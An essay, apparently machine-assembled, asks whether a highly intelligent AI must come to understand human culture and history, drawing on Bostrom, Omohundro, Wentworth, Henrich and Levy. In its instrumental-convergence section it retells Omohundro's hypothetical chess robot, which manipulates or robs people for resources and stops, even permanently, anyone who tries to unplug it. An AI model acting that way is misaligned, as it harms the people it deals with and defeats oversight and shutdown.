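# Does a sufficiently intelligent AI necessarily come to understand human culture and history?

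## What the question means by intelligence, understanding and necessity

Some people who write about advanced artificial intelligence take for granted that a very intelligent machine would understand human society at least as well as humans do. Others imagine a machine that is brilliant at reaching its goals but ignorant of human customs and history. The difference matters in practice because a machine that understands people can help, persuade or deceive them in ways that an ignorant one cannot.

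AlphaZero, a program that the AI company DeepMind presented in 2017, plays chess, Go and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) better than any person. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that it searched about 80,000 chess positions a second, against some 70 million for Stockfish, the conventional program it beat, so raw speed does not explain its strength. Yet AlphaZero contains no information about people. As Müller and Cannon (2021) point out in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, a chess program has no information about the world beyond the board, not even what the pieces look like.

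Developers first train a large language model to predict text, usually using a large share of what people have written, and then train it further to be useful. If asked about the French Revolution, a current model will explain the crown's debts, the summoning of the Estates General and historians' disagreement over the origins of the Terror.

The open question is whether a system far more capable than humans over a wide range of tasks would come to understand people through that capability alone. AlphaZero shows that a system can excel at one hard intellectual task without any knowledge of people, and language models show that a machine can hold a great deal of information about human society. Hardly anyone now disputes either point. The answer to the open question depends heavily on what "intelligent", "understand" and "necessarily" mean.

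### What counts as intelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose writings supplied much of the vocabulary of AI safety, uses "intelligence" in two ways. His 2014 book *Superintelligence*, as Müller and Cannon quote it, defines a superintelligence as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom 1998) gives an older version of the definition, which lists scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills among the domains. Wilks (2019) noted in a lecture on Bostrom's ideas that the definition has to cover many domains because computers have long outdone people in narrow ones such as arithmetic and chess.

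The other sense of intelligence is narrower. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) takes intelligence to be roughly the capacity for instrumental reasoning, meaning skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. An agent can use this skill to pursue any goal, such as Bostrom's example of counting the grains of sand on Boracay. He needed a definition that did not assume good values because he was arguing for the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. He adds in a parenthesis that an agent could be superintelligent without full instrumental rationality in every domain, so it might lack that rationality when dealing with human society.

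The definition by the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter fits this thinner sense. They propose that intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026), a review of attempts to define intelligence, reports that they arrived at this after collecting more than 70 earlier definitions. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Legg and Hutter wanted a measure that would fit humans, dogs, flies and disembodied software, so they did not tie it to any particular senses, environments or goals. On this account, human society is one environment among very many. AlphaZero still does poorly by this definition because it plays only three fixed games, and the definition, as presented in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, requires success across possibilities that cannot be wholly anticipated.

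General intelligence is a broader competence that covers nearly all the kinds of problem humans handle, including deciding which problem matters. Müller and Cannon illustrate this kind of decision with an army. A foot soldier looks for good ways to carry out an order, while a general has to keep working out what the problem is as the battle changes, and may decide to lose the battle in order to win the war. Bostrom's superintelligence is general intelligence raised far above the human level. Müller and Cannon doubt that one argument about AI risk can use both this sense of intelligence and the narrower one at once.

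It is unclear whether general intelligence includes knowledge of culture or only the ability to acquire it. Psychologists had the same difficulty when testing people. Legg and Hutter recount that John Raven built his test from sequences of abstract shapes as part of an effort to make testing more neutral between cultures, while David Wechsler's adult scale includes sections on knowledge and vocabulary. A clever newcomer to a society could do well on Raven's test and badly on parts of Wechsler's.

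Most recent definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the breadth of human ability, include knowledge of culture and history. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines it as matching the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores systems out of 100 across ten areas, and only a system with all 100 points counts as AGI. Social science, history and culture are worth two points each, and one sample question is about the main goals of the Congress of Vienna. A system that knew nothing of these three subjects could score at most 94, so it would not qualify. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, earned full marks for history and social science but none for culture. GPT-5, from 2025, earned one of the two culture points and 57 points overall, with zero for storing new memories. Even a high culture score is little evidence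 of knowledge of customs, because the questions are shallow. One sample involves naming the president of the United States, and another involves identifying someone from popular culture.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind proposal by Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), lists ten faculties, including "social cognition", the ability to interpret social information and respond appropriately in social situations. It has no separate faculty for history, and it places general knowledge of the world under memory. The framework covers only what a system can do, not how it works internally. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that few good tests of social cognition exist.

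### A gift refused twice

"Understanding" is an even broader term than "intelligence". Suppose that in some society a person offered a gift must refuse it twice and accept it on the third offer. There are at least four ways to understand this custom.

*Factual knowledge of a society* is the ability to state its customs, institutions, places and past events correctly. A visitor has it here if she can say "refuse twice, then accept", which she could learn from one line in a guidebook.

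*Predictive understanding* is the ability to forecast what a society's members will do, say or approve of. The guidebook line doesn't tell a visitor whether a grandmother will refuse twice when the gift is a child's drawing. Nor does it tell him whether the neighbours will think a foreigner rude, or just foreign, if he takes the first refusal at face value and puts the gift back in his bag. A visitor who can answer such questions reliably knows more than the rule. But a statistical program with records of ten thousand gifts might answer them too, without containing anything we could call a reason.

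*Interpretive understanding* is the ability to say what an act means to those who do it, and how their history gave it that meaning. Where people customarily refuse a gift before accepting it, the refusals may show that the recipient is not greedy, or they may let a poor giver keep something he cannot spare. The custom may also go back to a time of corrupt officials, when anyone who accepted quickly looked bribable. All three explanations fit the ordinary cases equally well, so predicting those cases well does not show that the forecaster has found the right one.

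*Participation* is living by a society's norms as a member whom others correct and hold to account. A woman who grew up with the custom refuses twice without thinking, and when she forgets, her aunt scolds her. She may never have put the rule into words.

Her case shows that the four do not build on one another in order. She participates with little explicit knowledge, while an anthropologist may know the rule, predict its exceptions and explain its origin without being a member. For AI, participation also differs from the other three because it depends partly on whether people treat the system as answerable, which no level of intelligence can guarantee. Nobody can participate in a past society, so if understanding required participation, no living historian would understand the France of 1789. The requirement is at least arguable for living cultures but looks too strong for history.

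*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of definitions of AGI, observes that the well-educated-adult definition does not state whether performing on request is enough. This matters when testing an understanding of customs, because a guest who refuses a gift correctly only after someone asks her to recall the local rules would pass an exam and still offend her hosts.

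### How strong a claim "necessarily" makes

The claim that a sufficiently intelligent AI *necessarily* understands human society can be true by definition, true of any such AI with access to the evidence, or true only of systems built in a certain way.

The first kind of necessity is definitional. If a superintelligence outdoes humans in virtually all domains of interest, as Bostrom defines it, and human society is one of those domains, then a superintelligence is good at the subject of human society. This conclusion is secure, but it tells us little about what a powerful AI must understand. A machine that surpassed everyone in physics, engineering and strategy but had no idea what a wedding is might not count as a superintelligence, yet it would be just as powerful. It might even count, since "virtually all" may allow for a missing domain. Bostrom's definition also concerns cognitive performance,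 so it could imply factual knowledge and good forecasts, and perhaps interpretation, but hardly membership in a society.

The claim about evidence is that any sufficiently intelligent agent will come to understand human society if it has books to read, recordings to study or living people to watch. This claim is more substantial because it is about how minds and the world work, and a single intelligent agent that had the evidence but never came to understand would refute it. Access to the evidence may not be enough, because an agent could have no reason to use it. Whether almost any goal would give it a reason is one of the main points in dispute.

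A more modest claim is about how AI systems are built. Every language model may learn a good deal about human society because its training material is full of information about it, while systems built differently may learn none. This claim could be true of every AI product on the market without implying anything about intelligence itself.

Writers on AI goals already distinguish what is logically possible from what is practical. Bostrom cautions in a footnote that under his orthogonality thesis, most pairings of intelligence and goal are logically possible but not necessarily easy to build. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, argues separately for theoretical but impractical agents and for agents that could physically exist. The same distinction applies to knowledge. A superb planner that has never registered the existence of human culture may be logically possible, yet never be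 built. Describing such a planner answers the claim that intelligence by its nature entails social understanding, but not the claim that the systems companies actually build will have that understanding.

### How the two kinds of system learn

Much of the evidence about real systems comes from language models and from programs that learn by self-play, and the two learn in very different ways.

Developers of a language model start with an enormous collection of text, including books, newspapers, web pages, forum posts and computer code. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, often many billions. Given a stretch of text, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training software compares those probabilities with the token that actually came next and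 adjusts the values slightly to make that token more probable. It repeats this for trillions of tokens. A model that reliably gives "Varennes" a high probability at the right point in a sentence about Louis XVI's flight from Paris in 1791 has in effect stored the fact that the flight ended there, though nobody entered it. Developers then train the model further on examples of good answers. They also have it produce its own answers, which people, other models or automatic checks score, and the software adjusts the values to make high-scoring answers more likely.

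In self-play, a system learns by playing against copies of itself, without human examples. The programmers of a system like AlphaZero supply the rules of the game and a network whose values start out random. For any position, the network gives a probability for each legal move and an estimate of who will win. A search procedure uses these numbers to look some moves ahead and pick a move. At first the play is nearly aimless. After each game, the training software adjusts the network so that its estimates better fit the actual result and its move probabilities better fit the results of the search. The improved network then plays the next games, so the opponent gets stronger at the same rate as the learner. *Learning to Play* (2026) recounts how DeepMind developed this method in stages. AlphaGo began with databases of games, AlphaGo Zero learned Go through self-play, and AlphaZero used one design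 for Go, chess and shogi. The rules of these games, which humans invented, were the only piece of human culture that AlphaZero received.

This difference limits what either kind of system can show. A language model gets its knowledge of society from the same text that gives it most of its other abilities, so having both does not show that one produces the other. AlphaZero shows that high ability is possible without social knowledge, but only within board games. A system with broad abilities that had learned without any human text would provide the strongest evidence, but nobody has built one.

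### The four views

There are four competing views about what to expect of a far more capable AI system. The first is that an intelligent agent would learn about human society because it needs that knowledge to reach almost any goal in a world full of people. The second is that general intelligence is built out of culture, so a mind without any culture would not be generally intelligent. The third, which contradicts the first two, is that a very intelligent system can do without knowledge of human society, since effective planning requires only what bears on the goal. The fourth is that a machine could know every recorded fact about a society and still not understand it, because understanding requires interpretation or participation.

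## The view that an intelligent agent would learn about society because it needs to

AlphaZero has no use for knowledge of people, because its actions affect only the game. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro considered a chess-playing robot that could act in the wider world. He used it as an example in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), where he argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that are present unless something explicitly counteracts them. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), he gives the robot the single goal of winning as many games as possible against good players.

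The robot needs computers to run on, and it could use money for chess books and tutors. People hold most of the computers and money, so it has to trade with, rob or manipulate them. Omohundro expects it to seek information by trading, spying or breaking in, and to look out for deception. It also has a reason to stop anyone who tries to unplug it, because it can't win games while unplugged. How it responds to the roboticist depends on what it believes he intends. If it thinks he will keep trying to unplug it, it has a reason to stop him permanently. The robot needs to take an interest in people to get far with its chess, even though nobody programmed it to do so.

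Bostrom generalized this reasoning into the instrumental convergence thesis, the claim that agents with very different goals would seek many of the same means, such as knowledge and resources. He expects such agents to value many kinds of information because better-informed decisions are more likely to succeed. He is wary of the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. People feel no urge to file a tax return, he notes, but filing averts trouble that would interfere with much else they want. The example also applies to learning about society, since filing a return requires some knowledge of the state that collects the tax.

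Applied to human society, the argument has four steps:

1. The agent has a goal, and to reach it the agent needs things such as electricity, computers, money or permission.
2. People control most of these things, and people can also stop the agent.
3. The agent's plans will therefore succeed more often if its beliefs about people are accurate.
4. An agent that is good at finding means to its goal will notice this and learn how people live and behave.

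Even Müller and Cannon, who reject the standard argument that AI threatens human existence, find this view somewhat persuasive. They grant that a superintelligence with purely instrumental abilities is possible, but their significant reservation is that such abilities would seem to require an understanding of agents and their intentions.

### When learning about people pays

People matter to an agent's plans only if its goal requires something from the human world, but even modest goals can. Calculating the digits of pi indefinitely, another of Bostrom's examples, takes ever more hardware and electricity, which people own. But an agent whose only goal is to win its current board game already has everything it needs.

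The agent also needs evidence. If its only inputs are the temperatures and pressures in a chemical plant, it has almost no evidence that the plant's operators hold weddings, however intelligent it is.

Finally, the agent has to gain more from learning than it gives up to learn. Bostrom uses the standard measure from decision theory, in which the value of information is the expected value of the best decision made with it, minus that of the best decision made without it. Suppose that an agent wants to run a power line across a field. It thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the field is ordinary pasture and a 20 per cent chance that villagers bury their dead there. A direct line is worth 100 units over pasture but loses 300 over graves, because the villagers would block the whole project. A detour is worth 60 in either case. Without more information, the direct line has an expected value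 of 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300 = 20, so the agent takes the detour and gets 60. If it can first find out what the field is, it will build straight across pasture and go round graves, which has an expected value of 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 60 = 92. The information is therefore worth 32 units, and the agent should get it if doing so uses up less than that.

This agent has no use for the words the villagers speak at the graveside, because it would take the same detour whatever they said. Bostrom concludes more generally that information has no value to an agent that knows it will never affect its decisions. He adds that an agent may prefer less knowledge when acquiring or storing it takes a lot of resources. An agent with reliable expert advice may also need little knowledge of its own. For example, an AI could hire a lawyer in Lagos instead of studying Nigerian law. It would still have to judge whether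 the lawyer was honest and competent, so advice reduces what the agent must know about people but doesn't remove the need to know something about them.

These exceptions matter less when an agent plans far ahead. An agent with a long future and an open-ended goal can rarely be sure that a fact will never matter, and a system that reads a thousand books in an afternoon spends little time on each. Omohundro similarly argues in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) that because competitors look for an agent's mistakes and take money from it, a self-improving system would have a reason to fix every possible weakness, including those that nobody exploits yet, provided that the repair does not take too many resources. Bostrom is more doubtful, arguing that an agent that does not expect to meet a clever bookmaker loses little by holding incoherent beliefs about odds. By the same reasoning, an agent that never expects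 to do business in Samoa loses little by being wrong about Samoan customs.

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow challenges the basis of the thesis. He used decision theory to study what an agent with randomly selected desires would choose, and concluded that it has no better than even odds of making choices that promote its own cognitive enhancement. This is a serious objection to any claim about all possible goals, but it is weaker for an agent that faces a long series of decisions, because what the agent learns early can help it later. Companies want to build AI systems of this kind, which would carry out long projects among people.

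### True by definition

The same conclusion follows more directly from Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, which already covers history and social life. But the conclusion is then true by definition and therefore uninformative. If an alleged superintelligence turned out not to understand people, it would no longer count as one, and we would not learn whether great skill in engineering brings skill with people.

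*Why We Need Friendly AI* makes a more substantive prediction, that an AI as skilled as humans at designing AI systems would improve itself repeatedly and might quickly surpass humanity in social aptitude as well as in manufacturing and scientific discovery. This could turn out false, since a system that gets better at design might produce successors that are better only at design. One way to explain why social aptitude should also rise is the instrumental argument, in which a system improves whatever it has a use for. The alternative is to find a reason why any good model of the world would contain the things that people think about.

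### Whether different minds would form the same concepts

John Wentworth, who researches how to make AI systems pursue what people intend, proposed such a reason in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021). His hypothesis holds that a wide variety of minds will come to reason about the world with roughly the same concepts, and that these are the concepts people use every day. An abstraction, in his sense, is a short summary of a complicated thing that keeps the information relevant far away from it. A gear consists of a huge number of jostling atoms, but to predict the gearbox you need only the gear's angle of rotation. If balls bounce around in a box without losing energy, chaos soon wipes out all trace of where each one started, leaving only their total energy, their number and the volume of the box.

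Wentworth connected this to goals in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022). What he calls the telephone theorem applies to worlds like ours, where things directly affect only their neighbours. Noise destroys most information as it passes from neighbour to neighbour, so only information that survives each step almost perfectly matters at a great distance. An agent that wants to change something far away can affect it only through that information. Agents with very different goals would therefore have reason to think in terms of the same summaries.

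Wentworth's everyday evidence is how quickly children learn words. A baby can learn "apple" from one or two examples. There are so many ways to sort pictures into apples and everything else that, by his estimate, learning the right one by brute force would take about two to the power of a million examples. He infers that the baby starts with a strong preference for a small set of candidate concepts. But babies have the same kind of brain as their parents, so how quickly they learn is only weak evidence about which concepts would come naturally to a machine.

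Wentworth also does not think that high performance alone produces familiar concepts. In principle, a system could scramble its inputs, unscramble its outputs and still behave optimally, with nothing recognisable in between. He expects natural concepts when the process that shapes a system also favours strategies that keep working when the data change a little. If he is right, a system's concepts come to resemble ours because of how it is trained, not because of intelligence as such.

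In 2021 Wentworth wrote that researchers lacked even the tools to test the hypothesis. A summary in the discussion under his post describes an early exercise with a randomly wired mathematical network. Two widely separated regions, each with 110 variables, shared information that fitted into roughly 3 to 10 dimensions. This supports the claim that short summaries are enough, but it does not show whether they match human concepts, since people have no concepts for the parts of random networks. A later review, *Natural Abstractions* (2023), formally proves several of the theoretical results and criticises the programme's progress and research methods.

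Trained networks provide another kind of evidence. Shallow Review's survey entry on this research, *Natural abstractions*, lists *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) by Minyoung Huh, Brian Cheung, Tongzhou Wang and Phillip Isola, which compares networks that learn from images with networks that learn from text. Using captioned pictures, the researchers tested whether pictures that an image network places close together have captions that a language network also places close together. The match was closer for larger and more capable networks, and Huh and colleagues proposed that both kinds of network are approaching a single statistical model of reality.

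This evidence is suggestive at best for knowledge of society. Huh and colleagues observed that a belief in freedom of speech is easy to write down but hard to put in a picture, so vision and language networks may have the least in common on social subjects. People also chose what to photograph and wrote the captions, so agreement between the networks may come partly from the world and partly from the people who described it.

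### From gears to debts

Wentworth's worked examples are nearly all physical, and it isn't obvious that the hypothesis applies to concepts like marriage or debt. One participant in the discussion of his post found it more plausible for trees than for justice, because human ideas of justice depend on social instincts with a long and chancy evolutionary history. But the participant added, and Wentworth agreed, that a concept becomes natural if sufficiently influential agents use it, because it then helps to predict things far away.

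Debt does very well by this standard. A mortgage doesn't change how a house looks, but it predicts a payment every month for decades, and who will lose the house if the payments stop. Marriage predicts who inherits and whom the hospital calls. An agent that had to forecast such things would do badly without some equivalent of these concepts. Wentworth also suggests that one sign of a word with no natural concept behind it is that people who use it get confused whenever they talk to one another. This rarely happens to bankers discussing "debt", but it often happens to people arguing about justice.

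Another society's concepts can still be hard to understand, even for observers with human brains and plenty of evidence. Another participant in the same discussion recounts a case from a 1995 book by Hutchins. Traditional navigators of the Caroline Islands, in Micronesia, sail between two islands by imagining a third and tracking its position against the stars. Some Western anthropologists mistook the third island for a refuge in case of trouble, but it can't be one, because the navigators sometimes use an island that doesn't exist. The navigators, in turn, had great difficulty with bird's-eye maps. Scholars eventually worked out what the third island was for, which gives the convergence view some support, but the first explanation that fitted the evidence was wrong.

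American law traditionally gave landowners control of everything above their land, to an indefinite height, until the aeroplane forced a change. Wentworth interprets such changes as people correcting a bad definition of a natural concept. That seems right for trees, which grow the same way however people define them. But definitions in social life can have effects of their own, since judges apply the wording of the law. An early airline that understood the natural concept of ownership but ignored the legal one could have lost in court.

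Wentworth accepts that an alien that observed the Earth but cared about nothing on its surface would probably have no concept of a tree. "Indifference has a similar effect to lack of data," he writes. The hypothesis therefore can't replace the instrumental argument. At most, it predicts which concepts an agent would form once it had some reason to attend to people.

In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer doubts that our concepts would serve a superintelligence well. He thinks it would probably have options that no human could have dreamed of, and that our concepts would fit those options awkwardly at best, much as an ant's concepts would fit the human study of infectious disease. He also notes that people may care what happens to ghosts, which puts an AI that realises there are none in a difficult position. The AI could still know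 our concepts, just as an estate agent who doesn't believe in ghosts can predict that some buyers will avoid a house where someone died violently. But the estate agent needs the concept of a ghost only to predict believers, whereas anyone who works with gears needs the concept of a gear for their own purposes. A superintelligence might likewise use a great many human concepts only to predict people.

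### How much an agent needs to know about a funeral

Suppose an agent depends on a single power station. It needs to know who runs the station, who could cut off the supply and what would persuade them not to. If one of the operators dies, it needs to know that the rest of the crew will be away at the funeral on Thursday. It can predict this from a rule that a death means a day's absence, without knowing whether the mourners believe their friend is in heaven.

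Defenders of the instrumental argument can reply that a rule like this will soon fail. Say the owners offer triple pay to anyone who works through the funeral. Past overtime records suggest that most of the crew will accept. Instead the offer insults them, everyone goes to the funeral, and the following week they walk out. To predict this, the agent would have to know that the crew feel they owe it to the dead man's family to attend, and that being offered money to stay away makes refusing a matter of honour. Knowing this wouldn't make the agent share their grief. On this view, people's motives depend on what things mean to them, so an agent that wants to predict their behaviour has to learn those meanings.

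The reply is good, but it proves less than it seems to. With enough records of funerals and insulting offers, a statistical forecaster might have predicted the walkout without any idea of why it happened. Such forecasting is probably all an agent needs in familiar situations. Records are a poorer guide to new situations, which a powerful agent would keep creating by making new kinds of offers and building new kinds of things. To predict how people would react, it would need an account of what they are trying to do and what they would resent, and that account would have to hold beyond the cases it was based on. So the instrumental case for interpretive understanding is strongest for an agent that changes people's lives in new ways, and weak for one that only does routine things such as paying its electricity bill.

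History is useful to an agent for similar reasons. Bostrom mentions the Luddites, handloom weavers who opposed the mechanised looms that would make their skills obsolete, and thinks they may have had good reason to. An agent that planned to automate a trade today would want to know what sort of opposition to expect. Compensation might have satisfied the weavers if they minded only the loss of income, but not if they minded losing a respected craft. Revolts, wars and bank panics are also rare, so most of the evidence about how people behave in them comes from the past. Other historical facts, such as the order of the Merovingian kings, seem much less likely to affect an agent's decisions.

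The need to understand people may also be temporary. Bostrom describes the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its brain. Similarly, an agent that had its own power stations, and that nobody could switch off, would gain far less from understanding people. If keeping that knowledge took resources it could use for something else, it would have a reason to discard it.

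## The view that general intelligence is itself built out of culture

A second argument for expecting social understanding is that most of what we call human intelligence is a stock of tools, concepts and methods that many generations have built up and that each person learns from others. A system that solves problems as well as humans do would have to acquire that stock. People made it for their own purposes and within their own institutions, so the system would learn a lot about them in the process. This argument applies even if the system needs nothing from people.

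Written numbers are a simple example. *Limits to Learning*, an online essay that applies this idea to AI, notes that Roman numerals dominated Western arithmetic for over a thousand years, although they are clumsy to calculate with and have no zero. The better system reached Europe from outside, partly through Latin translations of Arabic texts in the 12th and 13th centuries. Roman engineers were presumably as clever as people who now learn long division as children, but nobody had taught them the method.

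Each generation learns what earlier ones worked out, improves it slightly and passes it on, a process researchers call cumulative culture. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages* reports that even paper clips and dinner forks went through a series of inferior versions. It argues that in this way a population of moderately clever people can produce things no single genius could invent.

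### Explorers who starved where others lived

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich, whose 2015 book *The Secret of Our Success* popularised the idea, draws on the fate of lost explorers. The philosopher Neil Levy retells several of these cases in *The Earthling's Secret Weapon* (2016). In 1846 sea ice trapped two British ships at King William Island in the Canadian Arctic. Their commander, Sir John Franklin, was on his fourth Arctic voyage, and the ships were well supplied. The Netsilik Inuit regard the island as rich in resources, yet Franklin died, as did all 128 of his officers and crew, according to the Canadian research organisation CIFAR. Just over fifty years later, the Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the island and survived because the Netsilik taught him many of the skills he needed.

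Those skills were not obvious. To make a parka, the Inuit stretched, scraped, moistened and restretched caribou skins, then sewed them so that the garment held heat but let moisture out. They wore three layers of stockings, each of a different design, under two kinds of boots. Their snow houses stayed above 10°C inside when it was below −25°C outside, but the walls stayed near freezing, so they did not melt.

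In Australia in 1861, local Aboriginal people gave members of the Burke and Wills expedition cakes made from the seeds of the nardoo plant. The explorers did not want to depend on people they considered inferior, so they refused further help and prepared nardoo themselves. They ground the seeds and mixed the powder with water, as they had seen others do, but did not roast the seeds first. The food filled them up but deprived them of vitamin B, which probably hastened their deaths.

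Stories of failed expeditions are weak evidence on their own, because people remember disasters and the failures have other explanations. A review in Australian Book Review contrasts Burke with John McDouall Stuart and Augustus Gregory, who had the organisation and bushcraft he lacked. A party of 129 men also needs far more food than a few hunting families.

Techniques that a clever person might ruin by trying to improve them are better evidence. Bitter manioc, a root crop, contains cyanide, and cooks make it safe by leaching and toasting it at length. Henrich noted that amounts of cyanide too small to taste still do serious harm over the years. A cook who judged each step by its immediate results would therefore shorten the process without noticing the harm, whereas copying her mother's method would keep her healthy.

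Children seem inclined to copy in this way. Levy describes an experiment by Nagell, Olguin and Tomasello in which adults used a rake, tines down, to pull in out-of-reach sweets, many of which slipped through the gaps. Chimpanzees who watched this turned the rake over and used the flat side, which worked much better, but children tended to copy the adults. Levy infers that copying local practice must generally have served humans better than working things out for themselves.

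Experiments with adults suggest a larger role for individual reasoning. Derex and Boyd (2015), in *The foundations of the human cultural niche*, had people build virtual artefacts on a computer, alone or in groups. Reasoning was important for innovation, but groups made more complex artefacts than any isolated person could in the same time. Groups did best when learning from others was easy and the population was large and only partly connected.

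### Toddlers, chimpanzees and orangutans

None of this settles whether humans differ from other apes in general intelligence or in a talent for learning from one another. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, tried to test which it is. Under their cultural intelligence hypothesis, humans evolved special social skills for taking part and exchanging knowledge in cultural groups, and the rest of distinctively human thinking develops with the help of those skills. If humans only had more general intelligence, small children should beat apes by similar margins at physical and social problems. If the cultural hypothesis is right, there should be an age, before schooling and literacy, when children are no better than apes at physical problems but already much better at social ones.

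The researchers tested 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees in African sanctuaries and 32 orangutans in Indonesia. Each did 16 tasks, which took three to five hours in total over several days. The physical tasks included keeping track of a hidden reward as its container moved and judging which of two quantities was larger. In the social tasks, participants had to copy a solution they had just watched, follow someone's gaze or work out what a person was trying and failing to do. The table gives the share of trials each group got right.

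| | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Copying a demonstrated solution | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Recognising a failed intention | 85% | 59% | 56% |
| Reaching a reward with a stick | 23% | 74% | 38% |

This pattern fits poorly with the idea that children simply have more of every ability. Tomasello and Moll (2010) add that analyses of correlations in the data found no general intelligence factor, a single underlying ability that would account for how well individuals did across the tasks.

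The result is less clear than the averages make it look. Copying a demonstrated solution makes up a third of the social score, although it involved only three trials. Without it, the gap in social scores between children and chimpanzees would shrink from 38 percentage points to 20. Children also beat both apes on three of the four tasks about physical causes. Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that the distinctive human ability may be a grasp of hidden causes in general, including other people's intentions. The toddlers also equalled chimpanzees that were much older, ten years on average, so humans could still have a general advantage that grows during childhood.

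The tests may also be too coarse to pick up differences in general ability. *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* and *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* report that monkeys and ravens do about as well as great apes on the same or similar tasks.

Above all, the children had grown up among people and had been talking for about a year. The experiment therefore shows how well equipped toddlers are to absorb a culture, but not how they would think without one. Herrmann and colleagues hypothesize that a child raised outside any culture would develop few distinctively human skills, but nobody could ethically test this.

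### Whether a machine would need a culture

Levy uses cumulative culture to argue that superintelligent machines are less threatening than many people think. He distinguishes intelligence, the problem-solving power of a clever brain, from what he calls intellectual powers, what someone can actually work out and achieve. In his view, human intelligence is not much more impressive than a gorilla's, and culture accounts for most of the difference in achievement. He argues that we wrongly credit our own success to intelligence, and so tend to assume that a more intelligent machine would automatically achieve more.

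One objection is that culture only makes up for weaknesses of the human brain that a machine need not have. For example, people look for evidence that supports what they already believe, but engineers could build a machine that looks equally hard for evidence on both sides. Levy answers that this bias can be useful in a group. If two scientists each defend their own theory and attack the other's, together they may search more thoroughly than two impartial scientists would. He also doubts that faster processors would remove the need for mental shortcuts, because there is no limit to the facts that might be relevant to even a simple decision, such as where to have dinner.

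Levy sees no obstacle in principle to machines that read our novels, newspapers and anthropology journals, or to machines that develop a cumulative culture of their own. The second possibility makes it hard to use his argument to show that AI must understand human society. A thousand copies of a program that passed their discoveries to one another would have a cumulative culture, but it need not include anything about human institutions such as marriage or parliament. *The origins of human cumulative culture* traces our own cumulative culture to the social life of foragers, including pair bonding, extended kinship and frequent movement, none of which the copies would share. Levy does think such machines would have reasons, though not decisive ones, to keep humans flourishing, because groups reason better when their members hold diverse views and existing human diversity may take fewer resources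 to use than to simulate.

François Chollet, who created the machine-learning software Keras, made a stronger claim in a 2017 essay, *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion*. In passages quoted in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), he argues that intelligence is situational. In his view, an octopus is good at being an octopus and a human at being human, but neither is generally intelligent. He says most human intelligence lies outside the brain, in books, mathematics, science and computers. He writes that a clever person raised in the jungle would be "but a hairless ape", and mentions feral children as evidence, though he admits that such evidence is scarce.

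Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, replies by comparing culture to light. The visual part of the brain develops poorly in a child who sees nothing, because our ancestors always had light and evolution had no reason to manage without it. Children could likewise count on having other people around, so their dependence on culture doesn't mean every possible mind needs it. Engineers can also build things that natural selection never gave an animal, such as the wheels on a car.

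Chollet also appeals to a theorem that no problem-solving method beats chance when averaged over all possible problems. Yudkowsky answers that the real world is far more regular than a random sample of possible worlds, and he illustrates this with a rule for predicting a coin that may be biased. After M heads and N tails, Laplace's rule of succession puts the probability of heads on the next throw at (M + 1)/(M + N + 2), so after 150 heads and 75 tails it is 151/227, or about two-thirds. Someone who knew from the start that a coin came up heads 73 per cent of the time would predict better than the rule for the first few throws, but only slightly better after that. The rule's estimates would also soon become accurate for a coin with a 7 per cent chance of heads, for which the number 73 is useless. Similarly, a general learner could start with no cultural inheritance and catch up with someone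 brought up in it.

Yudkowsky agrees that any learner needs some experience but denies that it must need a great deal. He observes that human civilisation taught itself without help from aliens, and that a program surpassed human Go players in three days without learning from any human games. *Limits to Learning* objects that a Go program can generate as many practice games as it likes, whereas facts about the real world come from trying things and failing. Both points seem right. The first people had no culture to inherit, so intelligence can't strictly require an existing one, but they and their descendants took an extremely long time to develop algebra.

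*On the Shoulders of Giants*, an online essay, argues that it is easier to make a system that takes in our knowledge than one intelligent enough to rediscover it. If so, engineers are likely to build the first highly intelligent systems to learn from us, and those systems would need to share our language and concepts at least well enough to do that. One reader complained that the essay gave almost no arguments for this, and that learning from human data was trivially the whole point of machine learning. The complaint is fair, but the prediction fits language models well, since they get most of their abilities from human writing.

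### Large models as cultural technologies

A system that has absorbed an enormous amount of culture may still not understand it. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) argue that large models should not be seen as intelligent agents. They compare the models to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which let people use what others have learned. Their co-author Cosma Shalizi explains in a note signed CRS (2025) that a cultural technology changes how ideas pass from one mind to another, as printing did.

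Someone buying copper wire doesn't need to know about a strike at a mine or a new smelter, because the market price summarises their effects in one number. Farrell and colleagues regard a large model as a similar summary of a huge body of text and images, which loses much of the detail but has many uses. In their view, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is really dealing with thousands of earlier applicants and the people who rated the model's answers during training.

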